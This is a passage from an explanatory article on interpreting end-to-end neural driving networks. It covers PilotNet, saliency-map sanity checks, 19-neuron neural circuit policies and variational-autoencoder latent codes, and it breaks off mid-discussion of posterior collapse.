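# Interpreting End-to-End Neural Driving Controllers Through Latent Representations and Perturbation

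## End-to-end driving networks and why they are hard to explain

An end-to-end driving network is a single neural network that takes in sensor data, usually camera images, and outputs a steering command or a path for the car to follow. Engineers train it on recordings of human driving, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match what the drivers did. They don't write separate programs to find lanes, recognise other cars and plan a way between them. The idea goes back at least to 1989, when Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University steered a vehicle with ALVINN, a network of 30 hidden units. Such networks can drive on public roads, but there is no written account of why the car turned when it did. Researchers look for an explanation by reading the numbers the network computes between image and action, and by changing those numbers to see what happens.

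### One frame through PilotNet

PilotNet, NVIDIA's steering network, is simple enough to follow from input to output. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes nine layers with about 250,000 adjustable weights. Software crops each frame from a camera behind the windscreen to the part below the horizon and splits it into one brightness channel and two colour channels. The first layer rescales the pixel values by a fixed rule. Each of the next five layers, which are convolutional, slides small filters over its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. This produces a stack of grids, called activation maps, that become coarser from layer to layer. Three fully connected layers then reduce the last grids to one number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. Zero means straight ahead, a negative number means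 left, and a right-hand bend of 200 m radius gives 0.005. The car steers accordingly, and the process repeats 30 times a second.

The weights come from imitation learning, which means training a network to reproduce a demonstrator's actions. NVIDIA's drivers recorded about 72 hours of video together with their own steering. Training then minimises the mean squared error over N frames,

L = (1/N) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²,

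where ŷᵢ is the network's value of 1/r for frame i and yᵢ is the driver's. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how each weight contributed to the error and nudges it the other way.

Human drivers mostly keep to their lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of getting back into it. A network trained on those frames alone would let the car drift off the road. Bojarski and colleagues therefore added views from two side cameras and computed further views as if the car had shifted or rotated, each paired with a command that would bring the car back in two seconds. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an early robot, trained with shifted views only, that followed a path for a few tens of metres and then wandered off it. Adding rotated views fixed the problem.

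This procedure does not assign a job to any part of the network. The designers meant the convolutional layers to recognise the road and the fully connected layers to steer, but Bojarski and colleagues acknowledge that joint training makes it impossible to separate the two cleanly. On an unpaved road, the first two layers' activation maps showed the outline of the road, while in a forest with no road they showed mostly noise. The maps are decent evidence that the network learned to detect road edges from steering data alone, but they don't show how it turns those edges into a value of 1/r.

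### What a modular system exposes

The older way to build a self-driving car is to divide the work among separate parts. *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2017 survey, lists the usual ones as detectors for signs, lights, cars and pedestrians, as well as lane segmentation, motion estimation, tracking and scene reconstruction. Each part passes the next a result that a person can check. If the car brakes late for a pedestrian, an engineer can look in the log to find out whether the detector missed the pedestrian or the planner miscalculated the gap. Some designs fall between this approach and end-to-end driving. The same survey describes a network that estimates a few measures chosen in advance, such as the distance to surrounding cars, which then determine the driving action.

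In *Exploring Latent Pathways*, Bairouk, Maras and colleagues (2024) grant that rule-based modules are interpretable but say they generalise poorly to the range of conditions a car must handle. Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA object to the interfaces between modules, because any information a human designer did not think to pass from one module to the next is lost. They accept that end-to-end networks are harder to explain, writing that high performance "inevitably comes at the price of fine-grained explainability." Road results support their claim about performance. Their claim that the loss of explainability is inevitable is a conviction drawn from experience, and much of the research on latent representations in effect tests it.

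Newer systems output possible paths instead of a single steering angle. By 2020 PilotNet predicted seven trajectories, for staying in lane, changing lanes and taking a fork, because a steering angle does not determine a real car's path or show its planned path. Many current planners score a large set of candidate paths. Some draw the candidates from a fixed list, and others generate or refine them while driving. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) analyses models of this kind, which take in camera images, the car's speed and acceleration, and a command such as "left". The model estimates how well each candidate would avoid collisions, stay on drivable ground, obey traffic lights and make progress, and the car follows the best one.

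Those scores make the output easier to read than 1/r. A low collision score on a rejected path gives an engineer some information, but it doesn't identify which object in the scene produced the score. Motzkus and Bernhard point out that the clear interfaces that once allowed engineers to test each module separately are also gone.

### Open loop and closed loop

An end-to-end network has no interfaces to test, so engineers test its driving in two ways. Open-loop evaluation feeds the network a recorded drive and compares its outputs with the recording. In closed-loop evaluation, the outputs control a real or simulated car, so each action changes the next image.

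Suppose a controller on a straight road, where the correct curvature command is 0, outputs 0.0005 per metre on every frame, which is the curvature of a bend with a 2 km radius. In open loop the error stays at 0.0005. In closed loop the car follows the command, and its distance from the lane centre grows as roughly half the curvature times the square of the distance driven: 0.1 m after 20 m, 0.4 m after 40 m and 0.9 m after 60 m. At 20 metres per second, the car is a metre off after about three seconds. A controller that has learned to recover would correct the drift early, but one that has not will by then be receiving views unlike anything in its training data, and its errors will probably get worse.

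A low open-loop error is therefore a poor predictor of good driving. *Explorations and Lessons Learned in Building an Autonomous Formula SAE Car*, a 2019 account of a racing car with a PilotNet-style network, reports only a weak correlation between the loss on recorded human drives and how the car behaved.

NVIDIA's first simulator warped recorded video to show what the camera would have seen from wherever the network had steered the car. When the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted a human takeover and reset the car's position. Each takeover counted as six seconds of human driving, so ten takeovers in 600 seconds gave a score of 90% autonomy. On the road, the 2016 network steered for about 98% of a typical drive near the company's New Jersey office, excluding lane changes and turns. By 2020, the best version averaged about 500 km of highway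 between takeovers.

Closed-loop simulation can also mislead, as NVIDIA found in 2019. Scores in a later version of the simulator kept rising while driving on real roads became less stable. The simulator warps recorded images as if the world were flat, which bends poles, trees and anything else that stands up from the ground. The networks were steering by these distortions, which reveal how far the simulated car has left the recorded path. To measure this dependence, Bojarski and colleagues recorded the same parkway twice, once driving near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. A network that follows the road should return to the centre in both cases. On a scale where 100% means full dependence on the recorded path, networks trained on human paths often scored above 50%. Training on hand-labelled lane centres reduced the score to below 5%.

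In this case, the networks produced good outputs for a bad reason. The engineers discovered this because results in the simulator differed from those on the road, and because someone noticed that networks trained only to keep their lane were performing perfect lane changes. A method that could identify the reason directly from the network would have saved them this investigation.

### Latents, probes and three places to perturb

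Such a method works with the latent representation, which is all the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Each of these numbers is a latent variable. In PilotNet, the latent variables are the entries of the activation maps and the values in the fully connected layers. In the planners that Motzkus and Bernhard study, the latent variables of most interest form a vector, one per candidate path, directly before the scoring stage.

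Researchers can study latents by reading them or changing them. To read them, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some quantity, such as the car's speed or the position of another vehicle, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the controller may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers need a perturbation, which is any controlled change made to observe its effect. A perturbation to an internal activation is called an intervention.

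Researchers can perturb the input image, a latent code or a hidden activation. The simplest method is to shift, blur or paint over some of the image's pixels and observe the steering. This needs no access to the network's internals, but the edited image may not look like any real road. If the network compresses each image into a short latent code, researchers can change the code instead. Bairouk and colleagues move one variable of such a code up and down by two standard deviations, hold the others fixed, and decode the result into an image or pass it to the controller. Researchers can also change hidden activations in a network that was not designed for this. Motzkus and Bernhard first recode the activations into more readable components, then replace one component with its average over the dataset and record how much each score changes.

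### Heat maps over the road

The first explanations to become popular in driving were saliency maps, which colour the pixels that, by some measure, mattered most to the output. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) developed NVIDIA's version, *VisualBackProp*, as a debugging tool for steering networks. It averages the activation maps of each convolutional layer into one grid per layer. It then enlarges the deepest grid to the size of the one before, multiplies the two point by point, and repeats until the result is the size of the input image. A pixel ends up bright if it lies under strong activations at every depth. The computation took 2.0 milliseconds on a laptop graphics chip, which was fast enough to run live in the car. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a rival method that passes the output value back through the network layer by layer, took 24.6 milliseconds.

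The saliency maps highlighted lane markings, and parked cars where there were no markings, but not the lines of a crosswalk. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, then tested the maps by perturbing the images. They widened the highlighted regions of 200 images by 30 pixels and shifted them sideways while keeping the background fixed. The steering command changed in proportion to the shift, and nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

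This is evidence that steering depended on something inside the widened regions, but it is less clear how much it supports the map itself. Early PilotNet images were about 65 pixels high, so if the 30-pixel margin was applied at that size, the "salient" part included much of the road regardless of what the map had picked out.

The method itself also has a gap. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset*, a 2021 paper that used VisualBackProp, notes that the method ignores the fully connected layers and so may not show what produces the output. If an engineer replaced the weights of PilotNet's last three layers with random numbers, the steering would become worthless, but the heat map would not change.

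### The sanity checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned that kind of thought experiment into a test. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. A faithful explanation reflects what the network computes, not merely what a person finds plausible, so it should change once the learned weights are gone. In a second test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels with over 95% training accuracy and compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

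The plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, changed as it should when parts of the network were randomized. So did GradCAM, which weights the last convolutional layer's activations by their gradients. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, showed no change however much of the network was randomized. Its combination with GradCAM also failed this test.

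Two further methods, integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, gave intermediate results. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the correlation between the map's signed values before and after randomisation had dropped to zero almost at once. A person looking at the picture would have noticed nothing wrong. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical filter that uses no trained model, and found them strikingly similar. Lane markings and kerbs are edges, so a map that merely traced edges would look convincing on a road image.

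Later work has weakened the case for the randomisation test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the classification task, and that guided backpropagation passes on tasks built for the purpose. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that a map of pure noise scores very well, because noise never resembles other noise. They also argued that a faithful map should partly survive when only the upper layers are randomised, because a patch of grass that the untouched lower layers do not respond to stays irrelevant whatever happens above them. In their own test, which blurred image regions and measured the effect on the prediction, guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient. Passing the randomisation test is therefore weak evidence for a method, and failing it is a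 reason to investigate the method further before rejecting it.

The 2018 experiments tested classifiers of objects, digits and clothing, not driving networks, and did not include VisualBackProp. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) found no notable use of gradient-based maps in the field, so the methods tested were largely not the ones driving researchers used.

The first direct test on a steering network came in November 2026. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) search for a small image edit that changes the predicted steering by a set amount, then map the pixels the edit touched. When the network's weights were fully randomised, the map's rank correlation with the original fell from 1.00 to 0.56, so the map depends only partly on the learned weights.

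The researchers also deliberately trained one copy of the network to steer for the wrong reason, using a small patch in the corner of the image whose brightness encoded the answer. They trained another copy to keep using the road. On 60 test frames, the two copies agreed equally well with the original network's steering, but the map put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as expected by chance for the first copy and 0.7 times as much for the second. Image-level maps can therefore reveal that a network relies on a shortcut, at least when the shortcut is this obvious. But when the researchers used ordinary gradients to measure how far the network's evidence shifted between real scenes and synthetic copies, the results barely agreed with those of their own method for steering (rank correlation 0.13).

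Bairouk and colleagues cite the 2018 sanity checks as a reason to work with a readable latent code instead of explaining a convolutional network with heat maps. The checks support this conclusion less strongly than they suggest, since several maps passed. Motzkus and Bernhard raise an objection that no sanity check could settle, which is that a saliency map shows where in the image a model focuses but not what the model has learned to represent. A bright patch on a parked van does not show whether the network treats the van as an obstacle, the edge of the road or a sign that the lane is about to narrow.

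Researchers have responded to this difficulty in four ways. Some build controllers small enough to inspect unit by unit. Neural circuit policies, for example, are sparsely wired recurrent networks modelled on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. Others make the latent code decodable by using a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few random variables and learns to rebuild the image from them. A third group analyses a large planner after training with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the planner's activations as a combination of a few active features. The rest evaluate only the car's behaviour, for instance how far it drives between failures.

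## The case for small controllers modelled on a worm's nervous system

The most direct way to make a driving network understandable is to give it so few units that an engineer can examine each one. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) presents a controller with 19 neurons and 253 connections that turns 32 numbers from a camera image into a steering command. An engineer can plot the activity of all 19 neurons along a stretch of road and judge whether what each one responds to makes sense for driving. Nobody could do this by eye for a network with thousands of units. Ramin Hasani, one of the two lead researchers, made the strongest version of the claim in AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020): "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified."

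The design draws on the nervous system of the nematode *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. An earlier paper, *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (2018), took the circuit that makes the worm back away from a tap and trained it to park a rover. The researchers could then explain, at least qualitatively, how individual neurons contributed to the manoeuvre. Hasani's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), on which the driving paper draws, also describes a 39-neuron parking controller whose designers assigned each neuron's role in advance. In the driving controller, the wiring is partly random and training determines what each neuron does, so researchers have to work out the neurons' roles afterwards.

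### A neuron with a variable time constant

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, define the neuron by an equation for how its state x changes over time:

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)] x + f(x, I) A

Here I is the input. The constant τ sets how quickly the state decays towards zero when no input arrives. The function f is the strength with which the input acts on the neuron at that moment, and also depends on the states of the neurons that feed into it. A is the value towards which the input pulls the state, so a positive A excites the neuron and a negative A inhibits it.

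The function f pulls the state towards A in the last term and speeds up the decay inside the brackets. The neuron's effective time constant is therefore τ/(1 + τf), which shrinks as the input gets stronger, so the neuron reacts faster when it is strongly driven. The word "liquid" refers to this varying time constant.

Take a neuron with τ = 1 second and A = 1, and suppose that f is 4 per second while the road bends left and 0 otherwise. (In a trained network f would vary smoothly.) A computer advances the state in steps of length Δt with the formula

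x_new = (x + Δt f A) / (1 + Δt (1/τ + f)),

which comes from putting the new state wherever x appears outside f on the right-hand side, and then solving for it. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the first step into the bend gives (0 + 0.4)/1.5 = 0.27. The table follows the neuron through a bend that lasts 0.3 seconds. The last column shows an ordinary neuron with a fixed time constant of 1 second, whose input would bring it to the same final value, 0.8, if the bend went on for ever.

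| Time (s) | f during the step | Liquid neuron | Fixed time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

By the end of the bend, the liquid neuron has moved 70% of the way to 0.8, and the ordinary one has moved 25%. Both then decay at the same slow rate. The driving controller runs six such steps per camera frame, at 30 frames a second.

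Hasani and colleagues also prove that the state and the time constant stay within fixed limits. In the example, the state stays between 0 and 1 however extreme the input. If the largest value f can take is 4, the time constant stays between 0.2 and 1 second. These limits matter in a car because a drive lasts longer than the short sequences used in training. For the road tests, Hasani had to clip the states of the rival recurrent networks to between −5 and 5 to stop them from growing indefinitely.

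An engineer inspecting the network can read each neuron's state and current time constant at any moment.

### How the wiring produces 19 neurons and 253 connections

Lechner and colleagues arrange the controller in four layers. The sensory layer holds the 32 visual features. Behind it come 12 interneurons, 6 command neurons and 1 motor neuron, whose output sets the steering. The sensory neurons only pass values on, so the count of 19 covers the other three layers. A short procedure, which Hasani sets out in full, then draws the connections:

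1. Each sensory neuron connects to a fixed number of interneurons picked at random. A coin toss makes each connection excitatory or inhibitory.
2. Any interneuron still without an input receives as many connections as the average interneuron has, again from random sensory neurons.
3. The same two steps connect the interneurons to the command neurons.
4. A set number of further connections run between randomly picked command neurons, which gives the network its feedback loops.
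5. The motor neuron receives connections from a fixed number of random command neurons.

The controller resembles the worm's nervous system in its layered plan and sparseness, but Hasani notes that its wiring does not copy any natural circuit. The wiring rules leave about a quarter of the 969 connections that would exist if all 19 neurons received every visual feature and the output of every neuron.

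The count of 19 neurons still somewhat understates the driving controller's complexity. In its update formula, each connection has a strength, a target value, and two numbers that set the shape of its response. Four numbers for each of 253 connections make 1,012, close to the 1,065 trainable parameters that Hasani reports. An engineer can look at 19 activity traces, but fully explaining them would involve about a thousand numbers.

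A small convolutional network supplies the 32 features, and the two parts train together by imitation to predict the curvature of the path the human drove. Most of the recordings show straight road, so the training error gives more weight to frames from bends.

### Offline driving error

Hasani compared the controller with other networks on about five hours of driving around Boston, in dry, wet and snowy weather. The recordings excluded lane changes, crossings and congestion. Hasani divided them into ten equal parts and trained each network ten times, leaving out a different part each time and measuring the squared error on that part. The main comparison was with the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a widely used recurrent network with gates that help it retain information over long periods.

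| Network | Test error | Training error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural circuit policy (NCP), 19 neurons | 3.22 ± 3.92 | 0.43 ± 0.26 |
| NCP, fully connected | 5.18 ± 4.19 | 2.41 ± 3.44 |
| NCP, randomly wired | 5.19 ± 5.43 | 2.12 ± 2.93 |
| LSTM, 19 units | 3.38 ± 4.48 | 0.16 ± 0.06 |
| LSTM, 64 units | 3.17 ± 3.85 | 0.19 ± 0.05 |
| Convolutional network, no recurrence | 4.28 ± 4.63 | 1.41 ± 0.30 |

Hasani gives no unit for these errors. Curvature in the thesis is the car's rate of rotation divided by its speed, so the squared error would be in 1/m². But an error of 3.22 would then correspond to a turning circle with a radius of about half a metre. The values must therefore have a different scale and are useful only for comparing the networks with each other.

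The standard deviations are larger than the means in nearly every row because a few outliers dominate the squared error. The figures show no clear difference between the NCP and either LSTM. The gaps between the NCP and its randomly wired or fully connected versions are wider, but still smaller than the standard deviations. All the networks used the same ten splits, so comparing them split by split could be more conclusive than comparing their averages.

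The training errors are more informative about the wiring. The two rewired versions did badly even on their training data, and their results varied widely from run to run, which suggests that some runs failed to learn at all. The sparse layered wiring therefore seems to make liquid neurons easier to train. A small controller does not seem to need it, though, since an ordinary 19-unit LSTM did about as well.

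### Road tests and image noise

The road tests used a Toyota Prius on a private road system. Hasani's team recorded 94 minutes of driving on the test track and trained four networks on it: the NCP, a 64-unit LSTM, a 64-unit recurrent network with fixed time constants, and a convolutional network adapted from PilotNet. Each network then steered the car for laps of the same track at a constant 4.47 metres per second, about 10 miles an hour. Whenever the car left the road, a person steered it back and the team counted a crash.

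Each network drove five laps with clean images and a few more with random noise added to every pixel. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 0.55 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, enough to hide much of the scene. As the noise increased, the NCP left the road less often than the other three networks. In two incidents that Hasani examines at the highest noise level, the LSTM and the convolutional network drove off the road, while the NCP and the other recurrent network stayed on it.

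Hasani's explanation concerns memory. A convolutional network computes its command from one frame, so a corrupted frame produces a corrupted command. A recurrent network can compensate for a corrupted frame using earlier ones, but an LSTM may also learn links between distant frames that hold only in the training data. Lane keeping needs only the last few seconds of road. The liquid controller trains on sequences of about half a second and tends to lose older information, which Hasani considers an advantage for this task.

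In this test too, open-loop error was a poor predictor of closed-loop driving. Choosing a controller by open-loop error would have favoured the LSTM, which had the lowest error of the four on held-out recordings from the track (3.70, compared with 5.09 for the NCP).

It is harder to say how far the noise result extends, because it rests on two or three laps per network at each noise level, on the track where the team had recorded the training data. Independent noise on every pixel also differs from glare, fog or a dirty lens, which change whole regions of the image at once.

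Saliency maps of the convolutional layers changed least under noise in the NCP system. That system's maps highlighted the road near the horizon, whereas the LSTM system's maps mostly highlighted the roadside. All three recurrent systems had the same convolutional design, but Hasani trained the NCP's convolutional layers at a learning rate of 0.000025, one-twentieth of the rate for the other networks, after finding by trial that this worked better. The steadier maps could therefore come from the worm-like controller, the lower learning rate, or both.

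### Which neurons handle straights and turns

In his thesis, Hasani plotted the state and time constant of each of the 19 neurons on a map of the track to see what they do. One interneuron becomes active and reacts faster in left turns, and another becomes active in right turns. One command neuron stays on while the car drives straight and switches off in left turns, and another makes small corrections on straight road. The motor neuron's response becomes slower and smoother in bends. Most people could understand these plots within minutes, which is an advantage over a network like PilotNet.

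Hasani also applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which neural activity varies most. In the NCP, this direction accounted for 92% of the variation across all neurons, compared with 83% in the convolutional network, 60% in the recurrent network with fixed time constants and 51% in the LSTM. It separated bends from straights, and the next direction captured finer corrections.

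The 92% figure is, if anything, evidence against the conclusion Bairouk and colleagues draw from this analysis, that individual neurons specialise in driving straight or turning. If one direction explains nearly all the variation, the activity of most neurons rises and falls together or in exact opposition, which leaves little variation for separate roles. The controller is easy to summarise, but the summary may be little more than a measure of how sharply the car is turning.

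The plots also show only correlations. The left-turn interneuron is active in left turns, but this doesn't prove that the car needs it to turn left. An engineer could test this by holding the neuron at its average value while the car drives. Elsewhere in the thesis, Hasani removes units from trained LSTMs to check which ones matter, but the driving chapter reports no such test on the 19 neurons. The test would have been easy with so few neurons, and without it the claim to have identified every cell's role goes further than the evidence.

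### Scoring neurons with decision trees

People can interpret the same plot differently. *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses a score instead of visual inspection. This test is more rigorous, but it isn't independent, because Hasani and Rus are among the co-authors.

The method first runs the controller in simulation and records each neuron's activity alongside facts about the car, such as its distance from the lane centre and its heading error. For each neuron, a decision tree then learns to predict the activity from those facts through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each route through the tree is a rule that a person can read. For example, one rule might be that the neuron's activity is high when the car is right of the centre and pointing further right. Finally, a classifier learns to predict the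 rule from the neuron's activity. An engineer could then identify the active rule from the neuron alone on a real car, where the exact facts are unavailable.

Three scores measure how cleanly the neurons match the rules. The variance score measures whether a neuron's activity stays nearly constant while one rule applies. The mutual information gap is the difference, for each rule, between the two neurons whose activity carries the most information about it. A large gap means that one neuron clearly represents that rule. Modularity measures whether each neuron carries information about only one rule. Wang and colleagues compared these scores with three measures of how simple the rules are: the number of rules per neuron, the length of each rule, and the number of new concepts it introduces. Earlier research had found that people prefer explanations that do well on such measures and respond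 to them faster.

Six kinds of small network were tested on balancing a pendulum, making a simulated two-legged robot run, and following a lane in VISTA, a simulator built from real driving data. In the running task, the NCP came first on all six measures. One of its neurons followed the phases of the stride. Another peaked when the robot was about to trip, so an engineer might be able to monitor it as an early warning of failure.

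The driving results are more mixed. The table compares the NCP with the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is similar to the LSTM but simpler.

| Measure in the lane-following task | NCP | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance (lower is better) | 0.0068 | 0.0158 | 0.0172 |
| Mutual information gap (higher is better) | 0.390 | 0.161 | 0.195 |
| Modularity (higher is better) | 0.977 | 0.980 | 0.985 |
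| Rules per neuron (lower is better) | 4.12 | 3.88 | 4.25 |
| Length of each rule (lower is better) | 2.00 | 1.94 | 2.06 |
| New concepts (lower is better) | 1.88 | 1.75 | 2.38 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the NCP is the most interpretable overall, but acknowledge that on some measures it is only comparable with the best. It has a large lead on the mutual information gap. However, the GRU, which is not modelled on a worm's nervous system, produced the simplest rules on all three measures of simplicity. The paper also reports no spreads for the driving results, though it does for the other two tasks.

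The mutual information gap also ranked the driving networks in roughly the same order as the simplicity measures, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.77. Wang and colleagues take this as support for using the gap to measure interpretability. But with only six networks to rank, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

Wang and colleagues point out that people choose the facts used to build the trees' rules, and that these facts may not capture what the controller has learned. This limit matters more on the road than in a simulator. In the driving analysis, they concentrated on lane position and heading. If a neuron responded to shadows, and shadows tended to fall on the right side of the lane, the tree's rule would link the neuron to the car being on the right instead of to shadows. Each rule also covers a single instant, although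 these controllers were designed to use the recent past.

### Drones and later driving tests

*Causal Navigation by Continuous Time Neural Networks* (2021), by the researchers behind the driving controller, tested networks on flying a drone to a target using only camera images. Several kinds of network could reproduce recorded flights, but only those with liquid neurons completed the tasks when their own outputs steered the drone. The researchers report that the liquid networks' attention stayed on the target throughout the flight. MIT's *These neural networks know what they're doing* (2021) presents the work as a continuation of the 19-neuron driving study.

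In 2023 an MIT team flew real quadrotors with liquid networks. Robohub lists tests of range, of rotated, hidden and moving targets, and of multi-step loops between objects, all in places the networks had not seen in training, and reports that the networks outperformed other leading methods. In Tech Briefs' *Drones Navigate Unseen Environments with Liquid Neural Networks*, Daniela Rus describes the aim as training in one environment and deploying in a completely different one without further training. Robohub also attributes the networks' interpretability to parameters that change over time. This is misleading, because the trained weights stay fixed in flight and only the effective time constant varies, which does not by itself make a network easier to interpret. The flights are good evidence that liquid networks cope with new surroundings, but they did not test whether anyone could explain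 how the networks flew the drones.

In later work on small driving controllers, Clement (2025), at TU Wien, tested whether depth measurements improve steering and how best to combine them with camera images. The tests, on a small-scale car, used closed-loop drives as well as recordings.

*Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (February 2026) bears more directly on the case for worm-like wiring. It compares several kinds of recurrent network on lane keeping in VISTA. Each network has 19 neurons, but they are fully rather than sparsely connected. Some networks have conventional gates, and others have liquid neurons whose electrical capacitance varies as well as their resistance. The researchers measured how closely each neuron's activity followed the shape of the road, and found that all the networks were interpretable to some degree.

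This fits the 19-unit LSTM's good offline error and the GRU's simple rules. Much of the readability that Lechner and colleagues found probably comes from having few neurons and an easy task, and less from the worm-based design. That helps the broader argument for small controllers, since engineers could keep the readability while choosing whichever neuron model drives best.

### The front end that nobody can read

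The most serious objection is that engineers can inspect the 19-neuron controller but not the convolutional front end that feeds it. By Hasani's count, the front end has 79,420 parameters and the controller 1,065, so the part open to inspection makes up 1.3% of the system. The front end turns the image into 32 unlabelled features. An engineer can see that an interneuron becomes active in left turns because certain features rise, but not what in the image makes them rise.

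The errors that worry engineers most can go unnoticed in the front end. NVIDIA's networks, for instance, learned to steer by the distorted trees and poles in their simulator. Suppose the front end of an NCP did the same and encoded the distortion in one of its 32 features. The left-turn interneuron would still become active in left turns, the command neurons would still switch on and off in the right places, and every plot of the 19 neurons would look normal. Inspecting the controller can show how it combines its inputs, but not whether those inputs represent the road.

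With its front end counted, the NCP system is about a third of the size of NVIDIA's original PilotNet, which had about 250,000 weights. Lechner and colleagues contrast their system with black-box networks that are larger by orders of magnitude, and the convolutional network in the road tests had about 5.07 million parameters, 63 times as many as the whole NCP system. But that network was a version of PilotNet with much larger fully connected layers than the original.

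Defenders of small controllers can reply that a partial explanation is worth having. All the controller's information about the scene passes through 32 numbers, so anyone who could work out what those numbers mean would understand the whole chain from image to steering. That is a much smaller job than explaining every activation in a convolutional network. Hasani, Amini and Rus, who helped design the controller, took roughly this approach as co-authors of the 2024 paper by Bairouk and colleagues. The paper acknowledges that after-the-fact methods explain a convolutional front end only approximately. It keeps the NCP as the controller and replaces the front end with a variational autoencoder.

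## The case for a latent code that can be turned back into a picture

Bairouk and colleagues put a variational autoencoder (VAE) in front of the 19-neuron controller. Its encoder compresses the camera image into 32 latent variables, and its decoder turns those variables back into an image that an engineer can compare with the camera frame. If the frame shows a parked van but the decoded image shows an empty road, information about the van may never have reached the controller.

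The argument relies on the decoder receiving only the same 32 numbers as the controller. Any detail that varies correctly from frame to frame in the decoded image must therefore be in the code. A detail that appears in every decoded image may not be in the code, because the decoder's weights store what roads usually look like and can produce a plausible lane line without information from the code. A detail missing from the image may still be in the code, because the decoder may have failed to reproduce it.

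### How a variational autoencoder compresses an image

During training, a VAE handles each image in four steps:

1. The encoder computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent variable.
2. The computer draws a random number ε from a standard normal distribution and sets the latent variable to z = μ + σε. With a mean of 1.5, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a draw of −0.5, z is 1.4.
3. The decoder turns the full set of latent variables into an image.
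4. Backpropagation adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce a loss, which adds the reconstruction error (the pixel differences between the original and decoded images) to a penalty called the KL term.

Writing the random draw as μ + σε keeps the randomness outside the network's weights, so backpropagation can still compute how a change in μ or σ would alter the decoded image.

The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image lies from the prior, a standard normal distribution that is the same for every image. Summed over the latent variables, it is

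L_KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The table works it out for a variable that carries information about the image and for one that carries none.

| Latent variable | μ | σ | Calculation | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 1.5 | 0.2 | ½ (2.25 + 0.04 − 1 + 3.22) | 2.25 |
| Unused | 0 | 1 | ½ (0 + 1 − 1 − 0) | 0 |

The KL term penalizes the encoder for putting information into the code. Without this penalty, the encoder could shrink every σ to almost nothing and scatter the codes far apart, and a point between two codes might decode to nonsense. The penalty keeps the codes close together, so a small change in one variable usually produces a gradual change in the image. Engineers depend on this when they change a variable to see what it does.

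### When latent variables go unused

The KL penalty can also make a variable useless. If using a variable reduces the reconstruction error by less than it adds to the penalty, training pushes the variable to μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image. It is then pure noise, and the decoder learns to ignore it. Researchers call this posterior collapse, because the posterior (the variable's distribution once the image is known) has become the same as the prior. Collapse can be partial or full (*λ-VAE*, 2026). In a driving VAE, partial collapse would leave some variables unused, while full collapse would make the decoder produce the same average road whatever the camera records.

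A common explanation blames very flexible decoders or the approximations used in training. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, proved that collapse has a simpler condition. The proof needs only Bayes' rule, which gives the posterior of a latent variable z for data x as

p(z | x) ∝ p(z) p(x | z).

If the model makes the data equally probable for every value of z, the last factor is constant and the posterior equals the prior. The converse also holds, so a variable collapses if and only if its value does not affect the probability of the data. Wang, Blei and Cunningham call such a variable non-identifiable, which here refers only to whether the variable has any effect, not whether it has a fixed meaning.

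They illustrate the result with 5,000 data points from two well-separated clusters and a model whose latent variable assigns each point to one of two clusters. A flexible model can fit these data perfectly in two ways. Each model cluster can match one real cluster, or both can match the whole dataset, which makes the latent variable useless. Because the two fits are equally good, a better training algorithm would have no basis for choosing the useful one.

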